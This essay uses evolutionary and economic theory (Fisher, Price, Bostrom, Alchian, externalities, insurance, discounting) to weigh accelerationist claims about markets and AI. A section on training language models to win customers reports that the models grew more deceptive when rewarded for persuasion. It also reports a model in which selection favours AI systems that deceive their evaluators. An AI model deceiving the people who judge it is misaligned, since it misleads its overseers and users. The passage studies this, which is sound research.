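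Evolution can produce solutions that nobody designed, such as the sonar bats use to navigate. But selection also produced the tapeworm. Selection is the process by which variants that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up more of a population, whether or not they are good for people.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The founders base their case for variety on a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness is how fast an organism reproduces, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which measures how much individuals differ.

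Fisher claimed less than this. His theorem says that the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, if fitness is expressed relative to the population's average. Additive genetic variance comes from adding up the average effect of each gene, and is roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a simple version for organisms that copy themselves exactly:

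gain in average fitness per generation = Var(f) / M

Here f is the number of offspring an organism leaves and M is the average of f.

The founders leave out two conditions. The differences have to be heritable: a plant that is tall only because it grew in the sun doesn't pass its extra height on to its seedlings. The theorem also covers only what selection would do if the environment stayed the same. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, splits the total change into the gain from selection in the original environment and a further change, often a loss, as the environment alters. The environment includes rivals, which are improving too. Fisher thought the gain and the loss usually nearly cancel, because no species can keep multiplying forever. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, he suspected that evolution in other species mattered more than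 changes in climate.

Average fitness can even fall. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) describes a population in which selfish individuals leave more offspring than generous ones. Selection makes selfishness more common, which on its own would raise average fitness. But everyone then has more selfish neighbours, and the harm they do outweighs the gain. To describe the total change in fitness, Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, needs extra terms for the environment, crowding, new mutations and selection that favours middling individuals over extreme ones.

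### Three competing firms

The same arithmetic works for firms if capital takes the place of offspring. Suppose three firms start with $100 million each, and in one round their capital grows by factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4. The average growth factor is 1.10. The firms now have $90 million, $100 million and $140 million, so the third firm's share has risen from 33% to 42%. If each firm grows at the same rate again, the average, weighted by capital, is

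(90 × 0.9 + 100 × 1.0 + 140 × 1.4) / 330 ≈ 1.142

The average has risen by about 0.042. The original growth factors differ from their mean by −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, so their variance is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.0467. Dividing this by 1.10 gives 0.042, which matches the theorem.

If the firms compete for the same customers, the gain may disappear. Suppose the third firm's expansion makes customers harder to win and lowers every firm's growth factor by 0.05. The average is then about 1.09, below where it started.

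Competition also uses up the variety it depends on. After ten rounds at the original rates, the third firm has about 96% of the capital and the average rises by only about 0.006 a round. Adaptation then depends on new firms entering or old ones changing. More variance is not always better, either. If the first firm's growth factor were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the variance would be more than four times as large and the average would improve much faster, from 0.90 to 1.13. But it would still be lower than the 1.14 in the original example, because the extra variance comes entirely from the first firm doing worse.

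Now suppose that each unit of capital does some good or harm to society, worth +2 in the first firm, +1 in the second and −3 in the third. Average social value starts at 0. After one round it is

(90 × 2 + 100 × 1 − 140 × 3) / 330 ≈ −0.42

The economy is growing faster and doing more harm. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 explains why:

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / M + D

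Here z is social value per unit of capital, f is a firm's growth factor and M is the average growth factor. The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive if faster-growing firms tend to be more valuable to society and negative if they tend to be less valuable. D is the average change within firms, weighted by their new shares of capital, and is zero here because no firm changes what it does. The covariance is the average of −0.2 × 2, −0.1 × 1 and 0.3 × −3, or about −0.467, and dividing it by M = 1.10 gives −0.42.

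Fisher's theorem is the special case in which z is fitness itself. Fitness can't have a negative covariance with itself, so selection never lowers it. Nothing guarantees the same for social value. If the values in the example were −3, +1 and +2, the same growth would raise average social value to +0.33. Firms can also change their behaviour, and D measures that change. If the third firm reduced its harm from −3 to −1 without growing more slowly, the average would end at +0.42 instead of −0.42.

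Profit tends to track value when customers can judge a product, bear most of its effects themselves and can easily switch sellers. A restaurant that serves bad food soon loses its customers. In such markets, the cancelling that Fisher described is good for people, because when all the rivals improve, none of them makes much more profit and customers get better or cheaper products. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations and that most of the rest went to consumers. But a firm can also grow without providing more value, by hiding a product's defects, getting its customers addicted or harming outsiders. Taxes and legal liability can partly correct this.

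### Success without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian applied evolutionary reasoning to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He pointed out that nobody facing an uncertain future can know which choice will maximise profit, although economists usually assumed that firms maximise it. A firm survives if it makes a profit, whether through skill or luck. Alchian imagined motorists leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving would be on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would move too, even though the drivers were still choosing at random.

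This helps the accelerationists' argument, because it means markets can adapt even when every investor is guessing. It is also a reason not to admire the winners too much. If 1,024 fund managers predicted the market each year by tossing a coin, about one would be right ten years in a row. Investors would be tempted to give her their money, but she would be no more likely than the others to be right in the eleventh year. Moving capital to her would not improve anything, because her success isn't heritable.

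There is good evidence that markets select for more than luck. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan reported in 2006 that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retail during the 1990s came from productive new stores replacing less productive ones. In 2008 Foster, Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied makers of simple products such as concrete and sugar, and found that a plant's survival depended more on demand for its output than on its efficiency, since selection acts on profit and efficiency is only one source of profit.

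Alchian compared profit to natural selection, imitation to heredity and innovation to mutation. The comparison is useful, but firms differ from organisms in important ways. A firm can remake itself within months by copying a more successful rival's methods, which an animal can't do. Most mutations are undirected, but engineers usually have some idea of what they are trying to achieve. Investors can keep a company growing for years while it loses money, because they expect profits later. People also write the rules of the competition and can, for example, make fraud punishable by prison.

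Replacing blind mutation with deliberate design removes the guarantee in Fisher's theorem. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, and can even fall to zero, because a successor may have little in common with the system that designed it. Fitness does approach its highest reachable level if that level is finite and every system also leaves a minimum share of exact copies, which go on copying themselves unchanged. Adaptation therefore requires preserving what already works as well as experimentation, but the founders of e/acc emphasise only experimentation.

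### What competition could wear away

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) worries that competition could eventually eliminate everything people care about, even as the economy grew richer and more complex. He imagines a time when people can run copies of their minds on computers. Some copies hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then to write for them and finally to make their decisions. Copies that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and their rivals gradually outgrow them. This could lead to a very wealthy society with no conscious being left to enjoy it. In a second scenario, the workers are still conscious but never stop working, because anyone who spends time on music or friendship falls behind.

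Even a small disadvantage can reduce a group to a tiny share of the population. If enjoying life lowers a group's growth factor by 1% each round, its share falls from a half to about 27% after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. The group need not become poorer, since it may keep everything it has while others grow. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about how well existing people live could accept it, as long as those people's property was safe.

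The history of progress is only weak evidence that this won't happen. We could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, so the fact that it evolved here tells us little about how likely it was. Living standards have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, but digital minds could copy themselves far faster than people have children. Bostrom also doesn't think people could protect what they value simply by paying for it. More efficient rivals might take their property or get the laws changed, and people's descendants might not share their values. Each person also has a reason to let everyone else pay to preserve a way of life. Bostrom would tax the outsourcing of mental work, but he thinks only a single world authority could sustain such a policy, since any country that adopted it alone would fall behind. He claims only that nobody has good grounds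 for confidence that his scenarios won't happen.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the worry with more familiar examples in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch, a name he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, stands for a system that everyone in it may hate but nobody can change alone. In one example, rats arrive on an island full of food and have time to make art. Once the island is crowded, the rats that give up art to look for food leave more descendants, until no artists remain. Countries in an arms race are in a similar position, because all would be better off spending less on weapons, but none can safely disarm first.

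Alexander also lists four reasons why life isn't already like this. There are often spare resources, bodies have physical limits, competitors often succeed by giving people what they want, and people can coordinate. Humans have so far avoided the rats' fate partly by having fewer children. The worldwide average has fallen from about five per woman in the 1960s to a little over two, even though most countries could feed more. Bostrom would reply that this is temporary, since selection favours people who want large families. That may be true over many generations, but it leaves people a long time to change the rules.

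AI could weaken firms' incentive to serve people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that markets serve people largely because firms need them as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI systems can do most jobs more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff will lose business to firms that don't. People will then earn less and, as customers, have less influence over what firms produce. This could lead to two outcomes without anyone intending them. In the milder one, people stay well off through shares or welfare payments, but most economic activity no longer has much to do with them. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

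The argument depends heavily on who owns the AI. If people own the companies, they receive the profits and can still spend them. But the richest tenth of American households hold about nine-tenths of the shares that households own, so most people would have little of this protection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a lot to assume, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that firms would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that governments funded mainly by taxes on AI would have less reason to listen to citizens. Each step is plausible, but nobody yet knows how likely the whole sequence is.

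### Training language models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests on a small scale whether competing for an audience makes AI less honest. Two small language models wrote pairs of sales pitches for about 1,000 products. Another AI model played 20 customers and chose between the two pitches, and the researchers trained each small model on its winning pitches. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. Although they told the models to stay truthful, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons.

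The changes were mostly small in absolute terms. One model misrepresented products in 0.9% of its pitches before training and 1.4% afterwards. Its rate of disinformation on social media rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while the other model's fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. The simulated customers couldn't return a product, warn their friends or sue, so the experiment leaves out some of the things that keep real sellers honest. But it shows that a model can become less truthful when its trainers reward only persuasion. In terms of Price's equation, deception and success covaried positively in most cases.

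Harris reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If a system can get more computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who judge it, and these advantages add together, selection pushes both to their maximum. Harris suggests rewarding systems for their results on objective tests instead of asking people which ones they like, but customers usually choose the systems they like.

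### Does selection favour cooperation?

An optimist can reply that selection produces cooperation as well as ruthlessness. Cells cooperate in bodies, and strangers cooperate in firms. Gardner explains the main biological condition, which William Hamilton worked out in 1964. A gene for helping others spreads if

r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so helping spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

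Firms often deal with each other repeatedly, which can make honesty profitable even without kinship. Suppose two firms each earn 3 a round by dealing honestly. A firm that cheats earns 5 once, then 1 a round because its partner no longer trusts it. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if the chance of dealing again after each round is at least one half. This explains a good deal of decent behaviour in business without assuming kindness. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* goes further and argues that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. That helps if everyone stays at 95%, but if completely selfish people do better, selection will raise average selfishness again.

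Cooperation can harm outsiders, as when companies in a cartel cooperate at their customers' expense. Cooperation also depends on each side having something to offer. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries had taken over their work. People, unlike horses, own property and vote. If AI made human labour worth very little, those rights would protect people better than any natural tendency towards cooperation.

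### Does selection favour conscious minds?

The e/acc founders' *Notes* answer Bostrom's scenario of a society without consciousness by predicting that "zombie" intelligences, which think without experiencing anything, would lose out to conscious ones. The *Notes* describe consciousness as something that appears once intelligence becomes large and complex enough. The best evidence for the prediction is that evolution produced conscious animals, which it might not have done if consciousness were useless.

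The evolution of consciousness shows at most that it was useful in brains made of neurons. Birds evolved to fly by flapping their wings, but aeroplanes fly faster without flapping. Bostrom similarly argues that the human mind may be the best design only for something that has to run on a human brain. A machine that can copy its parts and connect them at high speed may do better without consciousness.

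Selection can favour consciousness only if it changes what a system does. It would not favour consciousness if an unconscious system could do everything a conscious one does at the same cost. Nor would it if every system that intelligent had to be conscious, because there would be no unconscious rivals. The founders' prediction therefore requires that unconscious systems be possible but perform worse. That could be true, but nobody can check without a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and none exists. Even if conscious minds do win, they might be the ones in Bostrom's second scenario, who never stop working.

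### Variety and brittleness

The founders' claim that suppressing variety makes a society brittle has better support. In 1948 the Soviet government banned genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's mistaken theories of heredity. Lysenko kept much of his influence until the mid-1960s, and Soviet biology fell far behind. In a country with many independent universities and seed companies, others could have kept working on genetics.

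Markets can suppress variety too. By 1970 about 85% of the maize in the United States carried a trait that made its pollen sterile, which saved seed companies the expense of removing the plants' tassels by hand. That year a fungus to which these plants were especially vulnerable destroyed about 15% of the national crop. The crop had become this uniform because each company cut its own costs, not because a planner told farmers to grow such similar plants.

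A regulation can reduce variety without making a society brittle, depending on what it removes. A mandatory safety test excludes the AI models that fail it, but requiring every company to build its models the same way is more dangerous, because all the models would share any hidden flaw in that method. The network states in the founders' footnote might provide useful variety in rules, but if they compete for capital as well as members, they may attract capital by weakening the protections their members want.

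Variety also helps only if people can survive the failures. When one of the three firms goes bankrupt, its owners lose their money and the other two carry on. Harris shows that even when nearly all systems approach the highest possible fitness, a small chance that one causes a catastrophe can outweigh all the good the others do. If an experiment could kill everyone, running more experiments at once would increase the danger, and nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

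## What market prices leave out, and how it can be put right

A firm that harms outsiders can outgrow its rivals because the harm never appears in its accounts. Such harm is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Suppose a coal plant spends $50 to make a megawatt-hour of electricity and sells it for $60, while its smoke does $40 of damage to people living downwind. The plant earns $10, but if its customers value the electricity at about what they pay, society as a whole is $30 worse off. Vaccines create a beneficial externality because a family that pays for one also protects its neighbours, who pay nothing. As a result, fewer families buy the vaccine than would be best for the town.

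Defenders of markets have long accepted this. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a factory owner can't confine smoke and noise to his own property, and that people need some substitute for prices in such cases. In 1960 Coase pointed out that the people involved can sometimes bargain instead. If the plant had only one neighbour and a $5 filter would stop most of the damage, she could buy the filter herself. A million neighbours would struggle to agree on who should pay, and many would wait for others to pay.

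### Public goods

Public goods can also go underfunded because people wait for others to pay. Many people can use these goods at once, and a seller can't easily withhold them from those who don't pay. Suppose 1,000 households would each gain $100 from a flood wall that costs $50,000. The wall is worth twice its cost, but each household does best if the others pay, so a company trying to sell it household by household may never raise the money.

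Knowledge is partly a public good. A patent lets an inventor charge for a new drug for some years, but nobody can patent a law of physics. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies spend too little on safety research for a similar reason, since the company that does the research pays for it and its rivals share the benefit. Andreessen allows for public goods when he writes that markets generate the wealth for "everything else we want to pay for", including basic research and national defence. Someone other than customers has to decide how much to spend on these goods.

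### The 2% that innovators keep

Andreessen stresses a benefit that prices leave out, the value innovators create for others. He cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the savings as profit or pass them on to customers through lower prices. Using data on American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus found that most of the gains went into lower prices. If firms had kept the savings, profits would have risen along with productivity. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the savings at first, and that their profits then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

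Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 a year forever, and the innovator earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. Discounted at 10% a year, the savings are worth $1,000 today and the innovator's profits about $23, or 2.3% of the savings. That is close to Nordhaus's figure of 2.2%. At a discount rate of 3%, the innovator's share would be less than 1%, because a lower rate gives more weight to later years, when the savings continue but the profits have mostly gone.

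The estimate is an average for a whole economy and includes productivity gains from publicly funded science as well as from firms. It measures how the gains are split between innovators and everyone else, but does not subtract harm to outsiders, so an innovation that is "philanthropic" by 50 to 1 could still do more harm than good. Nordhaus, whom Andreessen lists among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change and has argued for decades for a carbon tax.

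The figure drew different responses on two market-friendly blogs when it came out. In Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), the economist Don Boudreaux marvelled that society pays only $2.20 for every $100 of benefit, and relayed Nordhaus's suggestion that innovators work so cheaply because they are too optimistic. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) took it as a sign of "underinvestment in new ideas", only partly offset by the hope of fame.

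Suppose a research project would cost $10 million and create $100 million of benefits, but the firm could collect only $6 million of them. The firm won't do it, so everyone else misses out on the benefits. This is the standard economic case for public funding of research. The fact that innovators collect only a small share of the benefits doesn't prove the case on its own, since some would have gone ahead anyway, and firms do some research mainly to take customers from one another. A 2013 study of American firms by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen allowed for that kind of rivalry and estimated the return on research at about 55% for society and 21% for the firm that paid for it.

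Low rewards can distort the direction of research as well as the amount. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, so its maker sells very little of it even though having it makes everyone safer. Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks people have to choose good directions deliberately, because "maximize profit" won't automatically lead to them.

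### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

A firm can cause more harm than its assets can pay for. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the victims bear the rest. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) calls this the "judgment-proof problem".

Suppose a company worth $100 million is considering a project with a 99% chance of earning $20 million and a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $5 billion of damage.

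| | No accident (99%) | Accident (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$20 million | −$100 million | +$18.8 million |
| Victims | 0 | −$4,900 million | −$49 million |
| Everyone | +$20 million | −$5,000 million | −$30.2 million |

The project is profitable for the company but harmful on balance. The company would also neglect worthwhile precautions. A safety system that cost $2 million and halved the risk would prevent about $25 million of expected losses, but shareholders would have borne only $0.6 million of those losses, so they wouldn't buy it.

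Companies respond to this incentive. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5–9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. In New Mexico, the oil company Remnant filed for bankruptcy within four years of arriving and left behind 401 wells, many idle, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*.

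Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be left to sue even a company with unlimited assets.

### People not yet born

A person who will be born in 2200 can't bid against anyone alive today, so markets protect her only where somebody profits from doing so. The owner of a young forest has a reason to let it grow, because he can sell it in ten years to a buyer who expects to resell it. Nobody owns the climate of the twenty-third century, so nobody can profit in the same way from looking after it. Andreessen writes that "we owe the past, and the future", but market prices can't make anyone meet that obligation.

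Economists compare costs at different dates by discounting, which reduces a future amount by a fixed percentage for each year of delay:

present value = harm / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years. A harm of $1 trillion in 200 years is worth about $137 billion today at 1%, but only about $58 million at 5%. A government using the lower rate would spend over 2,000 times as much to prevent it.

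Some of this is ordinary finance. If $58 million earned 5% a year for two centuries, it would grow to $1 trillion, enough to compensate the victims. But hardly any fund lasts that long, and no fund can compensate the dead. A standard formula separates the reasons for discounting:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants are richer than we are, an extra dollar will mean less to them, and few people object to discounting for that reason. The dispute is about δ, which discounts welfare itself just because it comes later.

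In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive, and reached a discount rate of about 1.4%. Nordhaus replied that δ should fit the interest rates people accept in practice. He used 1.5% for δ and reached a discount rate of about 5.5%, so he recommended much smaller initial cuts in emissions. A δ of 1.5% means that one death today counts as much as about 20 deaths 200 years from now.

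The mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked out the theory behind the formula in 1928, thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". Longtermists agree, as does Cowen, who with Parfit argued against such discounting in 1992. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that without it each generation might have to save an enormous share of its income for its successors, and that people may reasonably give their own lives some extra weight. Arrow's objection limits how much we must sacrifice, but it doesn't show that a later death matters less.

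The practice extends to health. *Re-evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction* (Chen, Ang and colleagues, 2024) discounted both money and years of healthy life by 3% a year, so a healthy year three decades away counted for about 40% as much as one now. It also tested rates from 0 to 6%. The choice of rate has a moderate effect over 30 years but can determine the conclusion over 200.

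Economists have moved towards low rates for the distant future. In a survey of about 200 experts published in 2018, the median recommendation was 2%, and the most common answer for δ was zero. Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right rate is another reason to use a low one. Someone who thinks 1% and 5% equally likely to be right should average the two present values, $137 billion and $58 million, which gives about $68 billion. A single rate of about 1.35% would give the same answer.

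A low discount rate doesn't automatically favour caution over growth. Incomes that grow by 2% a year for 200 years end up about seven times as high as incomes that grow by 1%, and someone who cares about the people of 2226 should give weight to that difference.

### Taxes on harm

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. If the coal plant pays a $40 tax for the damage from each megawatt-hour, its costs rise to $90 and it loses money selling electricity at $60. If the $5 filter removes nine-tenths of the damage, the plant pays $50 to run, $5 for the filter and $4 in tax, and still makes $1.

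The tax office has to estimate the damage but needn't know that the filter exists. Each plant can fit one, change its fuel or close, whichever is cheapest. This answers part of Hayek's objection to planners, because the people who know how to reduce the harm are the ones who choose the method.

Taxes can work in practice. The economist Julius Andersson estimated that after Sweden introduced a carbon tax in the early 1990s and extended its sales tax to petrol, emissions from transport were about 11% lower than they would otherwise have been, with more than half of the reduction due to the carbon tax. But a tax office can't measure a 1% chance of a future disaster as it can measure fuel sales.

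### Liability with compulsory insurance

Under compulsory insurance, an insurer has to put a price on that chance. In the example of the $5 billion accident, an insurer covering everything beyond the company's own assets would have to charge at least $49 million. That is far more than the project could earn, so the company would drop the project.

From 2001, Texas similarly required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers charged more to firms with poor safety records or little money. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then did much less environmental harm and produced less. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, as one would expect if the small firms had been relying on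 bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage.

Companies' bonds were still too small to cover the clean-up. According to Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, they could post about $2,500 a well when plugging one cost $20,000 to $40,000. Owners can also pass on their liabilities by selling the wells. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, in which idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some of these sales are useful, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well producing, but others transfer the clean-up bill to a firm that will never pay it.

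Insurance can make accidents more likely because an insured firm has less to lose, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, safety rules and risk-based premiums outweigh this effect. Insurers may neglect these measures if they are competing for customers by underpricing the risk, or if everyone expects the government to bail the industry out. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends compulsory cover for frontier AI, limited to catastrophes and preferably provided by one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. This remedy relies on prices but not on competition between insurers.

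The model is nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, describes how nuclear insurers have too few accidents to calculate from, so they study how an accident might unfold and advise operators on preventing it. But American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for one accident at about $16 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for anything beyond that. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion.

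No insurance policy could pay out after human extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a smaller AI accident shows that the developer had risked an uninsurable one. This would give companies a reason to be careful, provided that smaller accidents happen first and reveal the danger.

### Prizes

A funder can offer a reward for benefits that market prices leave out. In 1714 the British Parliament promised up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Astronomers were the favourites, but the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem with an accurate sea clock. Parliament didn't have to guess who would succeed, and it paid nothing for most of the failures.

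Prizes have drawbacks. The funder must know in advance what success would look like, so a prize would have been little use for finding laws of physics that nobody had imagined. Inventors also need money before they win, and they have to trust the funder to pay. Harrison spent years arguing with the officials in charge and was 80 when Parliament granted him most of the remaining money.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

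An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist or is in short supply. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain why vaccines for poor countries may need one. Families there can pay little, however much they want the vaccine. A manufacturer also knows that once it has built a factory, buyers can press it to sell at barely more than the cost of each dose, so it may never build the factory. A binding promise made before construction removes that fear.

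In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The scheme started in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Manufacturers agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In return, a company that promised to supply a given share of the 200 million doses needed each year could claim the same share of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, or 15%, which entitled each company to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses.

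Besides the subsidy, Gavi spent $3.3 billion on the vaccines up to 2020. By the end of 2019 they had reached more than 215 million children in 60 countries, and coverage in the countries Gavi supports had risen to 49%, slightly above the world average. The Serum Institute of India joined as a supplier in 2020 at $2 a dose.

The effect of the commitment itself is harder to measure. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design it, admit that they have no valid comparison with a world without it. Instead, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in the same period without a commitment. The pneumococcal vaccine caught up with worldwide coverage nearly five years faster. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received it if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine.

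A later evaluation published by Gavi found that the scheme had increased supply and probably coverage, but found no evidence that it had sped up research on new vaccines. Price competition was weak, and there were serious shortages in the first few years. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), is harsher. It argues that the obstacle was price, not a lack of research, because a vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000. Pfizer and GSK collected 82% of the fund, and the designers set the price without knowing what a dose cost to make. MSF blames low early forecasts of demand for shortages that left 26 million children without access.

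Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50. They defend the price because the deaths that could have followed from offering too little would have been a far greater loss than the money wasted by offering too much. They calculate that $3.50 was better than $2 even if there was only a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower offer. The 4% figure depends on what else the savings could have bought, but the reasoning is sound for a buyer who doesn't know the seller's costs.

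Estimates of the benefit have fallen. Kremer and colleagues credited the vaccines with saving 700,000 lives by 2020, at $83 per year of healthy life. Chen and colleagues, using newer evidence from poor countries, estimate 697,000 deaths prevented from 2000 to 2030, of which 517,000 come after 2019, leaving only about 180,000 before 2020. They put the cost at $851 per healthy year, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power. The two studies cover different countries, and their costs aren't directly comparable. The vaccines still look worthwhile in many countries, though less of a bargain than their supporters first believed.

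CGD, a think tank that helped develop the pneumococcal scheme, has set up a working group to design a similar commitment for tests that diagnose sepsis in newborns.

### When governments fail too

Each of these remedies needs a government or a large donor to set a price, a prize or a level of cover. Public choice, a branch of economics that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found in the 1960s, assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as everyone else does. A small industry with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of people who each lose a little. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that American sugar policy costs consumers $2.5–3.5 billion a year. That is roughly $10 a person, too little for most people to write to Congress about, but the policy is worth a great deal to sugar growers.

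The same pressures affect price-based remedies. Kremer and colleagues note that companies with a nearly finished product have the most reason to lobby for a purchase commitment, and that politicians prefer targets they can reach while still in office. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) reports that federal officials raised the minimum bonds for oil wells under President Biden, the first adjustment since 1960. Wyoming has since created a state-backed pool to help small producers, who say the higher bonds were too great a financial risk. People who will be born in 2200 have no vote in these decisions, just as they can't buy anything in today's markets.

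The economist Harold Demsetz warned in 1969 against comparing a real market with an ideal government, and the warning applies equally in reverse. For any particular harm, a policy is worth having if

H₀ > H₁ + C

where H₀ is the harm without the policy, H₁ is the harm that remains with it, and C is everything the policy costs, including useful products that never reach the market. Answering this takes data on the same industry with and without the rule. If small Texan drillers had cut production but gone on polluting as before, that would have been evidence of government failure. They polluted less, which counts in the rule's favour, though a full answer would also need the value of the lost oil.

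Evidence on other regulations is mixed. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1997 that the Clean Air Act had produced about $22 trillion of benefits between 1970 and 1990 at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. The agency was judging its own work, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 40 to reverse the conclusion. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that a 1962 law requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little sign that the remaining drugs were better. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law.

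Nobody can measure H₀ for a disaster that has never happened. Near misses, safety tests, and the premium an insurer would charge to bear the whole loss all give some indication of it, though the premium does so only if the insurer has enough money to pay.

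## Whether anyone can plan for the distant future

Longtermists want to compare policies by their effects over centuries, and the founders of e/acc think this is hopeless. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that societies are chaotic, so small differences grow into large ones, and that planners can observe only part of what happens. Planners' models are also crude, typically tracing a policy's direct effects and perhaps one round of reactions. The founders don't think total surveillance would help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to a model that people could understand. They conclude that controlling a society accurately is "practically impossible".

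China's one-child policy was an attempt to plan for the distant future. Around 1980 a group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist, projected that China's population would pass 4 billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each. The government introduced the policy at about the same time. But fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three, and it was falling across much of East Asia without such a law. China's population began to shrink in 2022, and the government now pays parents a subsidy for each young child.

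### Chaos and predictable averages

A one-line formula is enough to produce chaos. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it according to the rule

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.538, then 0.994. A second run that starts from 0.300001 stays close to the first for a dozen or so steps, but after about 20 steps the two are unrelated. The gap roughly doubles at each step, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten steps.

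The long-run behaviour of x is nevertheless easy to predict. From almost any starting point, x averages 0.5 and spends a third of its time below 0.25. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Controlling x is also easy. Replacing the 4 in the rule with 2.8 stops the chaos, and x settles at about 0.64.

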